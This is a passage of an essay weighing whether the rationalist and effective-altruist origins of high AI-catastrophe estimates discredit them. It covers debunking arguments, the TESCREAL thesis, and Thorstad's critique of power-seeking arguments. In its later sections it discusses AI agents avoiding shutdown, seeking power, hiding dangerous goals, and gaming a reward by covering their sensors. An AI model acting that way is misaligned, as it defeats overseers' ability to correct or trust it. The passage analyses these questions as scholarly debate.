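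The record on capabilities is therefore a good reason to revise a low estimate that depended on slow progress, but not for someone who already expected fast progress to become more afraid. Ines would need evidence about control to change the four-to-one odds, such as whether systems evade shutdown outside the laboratory or whether alignment methods keep working as systems become more capable. The question about METR's tests bears on control more directly than any mathematics score does, and its deadline is the end of 2030.

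## Does a shared origin discredit an estimate?

A good record of forecasting AI's abilities is weak evidence of whether people will keep control of it. Without a direct test, critics often ask where the high estimates came from. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Practitioners give high estimates because of the rationalist and effective altruist communities.
2. The communities would have produced those estimates whether or not AI was dangerous.
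3. The estimates are therefore little evidence that AI is dangerous.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It is an objection to a reason for holding a belief, not to the belief itself. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no reason to think so, because it would be the same in a freezing room.

Someone who goes further and concludes that AI is safe commits the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim only by its source. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about molecules, but chemists later confirmed the ring structure by other means.

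Bayes' theorem shows how far debunking a community's alarm about AI should lower an outsider's estimate. Suppose an outsider with a p(doom) of 5% learns that a community is alarmed. If the community had a 90% chance of being alarmed in a world where AI was heading for catastrophe and a 45% chance in a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the outsider should move to about 9.5%. If the critics are completely right, and the community had a 90% chance of being alarmed in either world, the ratio is 1 and the outsider should stay at 5%, with no reason to go lower.

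### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Most people hold some beliefs they would not hold if they had studied somewhere else. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave himself as an example in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a young man he chose Oxford over Harvard, and there he learned to distinguish statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements that are true because of how the world is. Philosophers of his generation who went to Harvard mostly rejected the distinction. Cohen thought his reasons for accepting it were good, but he suspected that if he had gone to Harvard, he would have found the reasons for rejecting it just as good.

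An AI researcher could make the same discovery. Suppose Leila has to choose between a safety fellowship in Berkeley and a robotics laboratory whose director thinks talk of extinction is silly. She picks Berkeley because a friend lives there, and three years later her p(doom) is 20%. She suspects it would be 1% if her friend had lived somewhere else.

In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), Roger White doubts that discoveries of this kind add much to the ordinary problem of disagreement. Leila already knew that capable people at the robotics laboratory disagreed with her. Their disagreement may have been a good reason to lower her estimate, but if so, she had that reason before she thought about her friend, and if not, her choice of city hardly makes it one.

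How far Leila should move her estimate depends on whom she considers as reliable as herself. Adam Elga argued in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007) that people should judge this without relying on their own view of the disputed question. If Leila would have expected a colleague to be right as often as she is, she can't consider the colleague less reliable merely because they disagree. Elga thought this was harder to apply to disputes such as abortion, where two friends may disagree about so many connected questions that neither regards the other as an equal on the subject. AI risk is similar, because a worried researcher and a sceptical superforecaster also disagree about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust theoretical arguments, so each can find grounds for discounting the other.

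Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, notes that such influences on belief are everywhere, which has led some philosophers to doubt many of our beliefs and others to doubt that the influences matter. On her view, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Leila would have such a reason if her teachers had a poor record on similar questions, but not merely because another laboratory would have taught her something different. Everyone who learned about evolution at school would also have been taught something different at some other school.

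Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that an irrelevant cause of a belief may still matter even when it doesn't oblige someone to give the belief up. Leila might keep her 20% estimate for now but read the robotics director's best paper before she bases her career on that estimate.

### Would the communities have been alarmed anyway?

The claim that practitioners got their estimates from the communities is true of some of them at most. It fits Evan Hubinger's career much better than Yoshua Bengio's.

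It is harder to say whether the communities would have been alarmed in a world where AI was safe. Their high estimates came before most of the evidence. Members who stop worrying may also leave, so the communities could remain alarmed even if many members changed their minds.

Neither rationalism nor effective altruism began with a fixed belief in catastrophe. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, and later became preoccupied with its dangers. Effective altruists first focused on global poverty. Both movements changed course largely because of arguments. The concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting study said that an agreed solution to the alignment problem would remove most of their worry.

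People can follow an argument carefully and still be wrong if one of its premises is false. For most of the communities' history there were no powerful AI systems to observe, so a mistaken premise could go uncorrected for years. That is a good reason to discount the communities' early agreement heavily, but a weaker reason to discount estimates from people who have since tested the premises on real systems.

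### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a much broader argument about origins in their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle". The name is an acronym for rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and four older futurist ideologies:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds
- extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism that sees no natural limit to intelligence, growth or lifespan
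- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will cause a sudden break in human history
- cosmism, the hope that minds descended from ours will spread through the universe and re-engineer it

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres studied the movements' own writings, news reports about their finances, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven ideologies have overlapping members and a common ancestor in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. Gebru and Torres say that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes and preoccupation with IQ persist in the movements. They also argue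 that wealthy believers drive the race to build AGI, although many people who work on it don't share the ideology.

Their account bears on p(doom) mainly because it describes the bundle's ideologies as expecting AGI either to solve humanity's problems or to destroy humanity. Someone who has absorbed this view may divide most of their credence between those two outcomes and neglect the possibility that AI will be an ordinary technology with ordinary harms. Even a strong optimist might then assign 10% to extinction. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, adds that people immersed in these circles no longer notice such assumptions. If so, the communities could have produced high estimates without learning anything about AI.

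Scholars and campaigners still use the thesis. *Whose Safety?* (2026) relies on it to argue that the AI safety community's ties to eugenics make anti-Blackness harder to address. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, applies it to Dario Amodei, citing a *New York Times* profile. In 2007, a decade before he advised Open Philanthropy, Amodei had just read *The Singularity Is Near*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and told a friend that machines might surpass the human brain within their lifetimes.

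Torres read the same book at about the same time. Kurzweil had written earlier that a planet in our position had a "better than even chance" of surviving, and Torres was appalled that anyone would accept such odds. The book nevertheless persuaded Torres that the technology was inevitable, and Torres later worked as a research assistant on its sequel before rejecting the whole outlook. Amodei founded an AI company and Torres is now founding an institute to oppose the ideology, so what someone read in 2007 is evidently a poor predictor of what they believe now.

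### Replies to Gebru and Torres

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths that AI could prevent. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will largely determine its course. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

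Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. Brennan also thinks the main dispute is factual. Whatever their philosophy, people will make AI a priority if they expect it to threaten human survival within thirty years, and will worry more about climate change if they don't.

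The thesis can't fully explain a high p(doom) if the same assumptions lead Yudkowsky to near-certainty of doom and Andreessen to confidence in a splendid future. The assumptions better explain why both men think AI matters so much. Ethan Zuckerman writes in Prospect that doomers and accelerationists are both sincere, and Torres has called the futures they hope for "more or less identical", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

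The history of eugenics is relevant to what these movements value and whom they might neglect, but it has little bearing on whether an AI system would resist shutdown. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and statisticians still use it despite his views on heredity.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument about AI itself, which would hold even if their history were wrong. They argue that engineers test a system against the job it is supposed to do, and a system that is supposed to do everything has no defined job, so nobody can test it properly for safety. This reason to worry about AGI doesn't depend on superintelligence or hostile goals. Torres has also written, in a passage that Brennan quotes, that if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".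 Torres is a former longtermist and may owe some of that pessimism to the movement.

### Are climate scientists in the same position?

Climate scientists also share textbooks, teachers and funders, and people who care about the environment are probably more likely to enter the field. Many of their models share code, so their errors overlap and counting models exaggerates the number of independent checks. Opponents of climate policy have often dismissed the scientists' agreement as groupthink.

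That argument fails against the main findings about warming, because the field would probably have noticed if they were wrong. In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and any well-equipped laboratory can repeat the measurement. Researchers have also had decades to test their forecasts. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with those temperatures, and the number rose to 14 after adjustment for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

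The physicist Richard Muller distrusted existing temperature records, so he assembled a team to reanalyse them. Some of the team's money came from a foundation linked to the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 Muller announced that global warming was real and that humans were almost entirely responsible.

AI risk has nothing comparable for its most disputed step, from a capable system to the permanent defeat of humanity. Practitioners can test whether today's systems evade shutdown, and they can eventually check forecasts of AI's abilities against what happens. But no accepted model turns those results into a probability of extinction, so someone like Muller could not recalculate that probability from the data.

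The usual comparison is also slightly unfair to AI practitioners, because it sets their most speculative claim against climate scientists' best-supported one. The claim that the planet will warm is more like the claim that AI will become much more capable, since both extend measured trends and people have tested forecasts of both. P(doom) is more like the chance that climate change will cause human extinction, which Toby Ord puts at one in a thousand, as Brennan mentions. Ord's figure is also a judgement, and shared training would be a fair reason for caution about either number.

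### Low estimates have origins too

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions. The world usually changes little over such short periods, so people who predict continuity tend to do well. A group that qualifies in this way might give a low p(doom) even if AI were about to cause a catastrophe, because an unprecedented disaster has no past frequency on which to base an estimate. The debunking argument therefore applies about as well to their 0.38% as to the communities' 25%.

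Academic researchers face their own pressures. When most of them dismissed AI catastrophe as fringe, a worried student had good reason to keep quiet or leave. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and those who did tended to share other beliefs. Sceptical opinions may therefore cluster, as worried ones do.

People on both sides of the AI risk debate try to explain what causes their opponents' beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments into chains of reasoning and counts the speakers who used each one. Two speakers traced the fear of AI to fiction and culture, and one traced it to men's anxiety about losing status to a smarter machine. Six blamed complacency and denial for delays in making AI safe. These explanations could all be correct without showing how likely a catastrophe is.

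Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines the habit of rejecting what people say by attributing biases to them, and asks how often this can justify keeping one's own view. Discounting only one side for bias can change an estimate a great deal. If an outsider averages a community's estimate of 20% with superforecasters' 0.4%, weighting them equally on the log-odds scale, the result is about 3%. If the outsider then cuts only the community's weight to a fifth because its members think alike, the result falls to 0.8%. Making the same cut for both groups returns the average to 3%, though both should then count for less against the outsider's own prior. Nobody has measured which group's errors overlap more, so an outsider has little basis for discounting only one of them.

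### How can an outsider weigh the estimates?

People who share an argument can also share its mistakes, so it makes sense to count separate arguments before counting the people who hold them. Fifty practitioners who all expect misaligned systems to seize power are relying on one argument. A biologist who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus is relying on a second, and a political scientist who expects people to hand over power gradually is relying on a third. Someone who wants to know how much support there is for a 10% estimate can learn more from these three arguments than from hearing the first one from another forty-seven people.

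It also helps to ask practitioners for their independent impressions, their reasons, and what result would change their minds. A published figure may already include other people's opinions, as Geoffrey Hinton's did.

An outsider can then judge the shared argument directly, though careful objections used to be hard to find. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that sceptics had made their case widely in the media, but that hardly any scholarly publications developed it rigorously. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad gives a detailed objection to the argument behind many high estimates. Thorstad, a philosopher, co-edited the book in which Joe Carlsmith published a newer version of that argument, so his ties would have been a poor guide to his conclusion.

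Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't establish it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system would have to care remarkably little about humanity to accept ruining it in order to gain power.

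Some researchers expect training to produce such systems by accident. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong like this, but notes that many examples come from very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research, and explained why that would be wrong.

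This is the weakest part of his case. A system can know what people consider wrong without being motivated to avoid it, and Thorstad himself points out that a system with dangerous goals would have good reason to hide them.

He is more persuasive about a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or move to any of three other states and stay there. If someone assigns four different rewards to the four states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time, so a patient agent will avoid it in the other three-quarters of cases. With 99 alternatives, the agent will avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

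Thorstad answers that developers don't hand out goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but adding further ways to harm her doesn't make a decent person more likely to do so. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 300 states and there are three alternatives outside it, the same counting method predicts that the agent will choose Dreamland 99% of the time. Either developers can remove the danger with this trick, or a clever agent will see through it and counting states is of little use for predicting its behaviour.

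Defenders of the argument can reply that a failed proof doesn't make its conclusion false, and that Carlsmith needs only some systems to seek power on a large scale, so showing that most would not isn't enough. Thorstad concludes only that the argument needs more specific assumptions about how developers build and train AI systems, not that there is no danger. Researchers can test at least some of those assumptions.

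The effect on p(doom) depends on which reply a reader accepts. If Thorstad's objection persuades a reader to halve each of Carlsmith's 2021 figures for alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking, the reader's total would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%. Everyone else who relied on those figures and finds the objection equally convincing should make the same reduction, whether they learned the argument in Berkeley or worked it out alone. The biologist who fears an engineered virus would have no reason to change her estimate.
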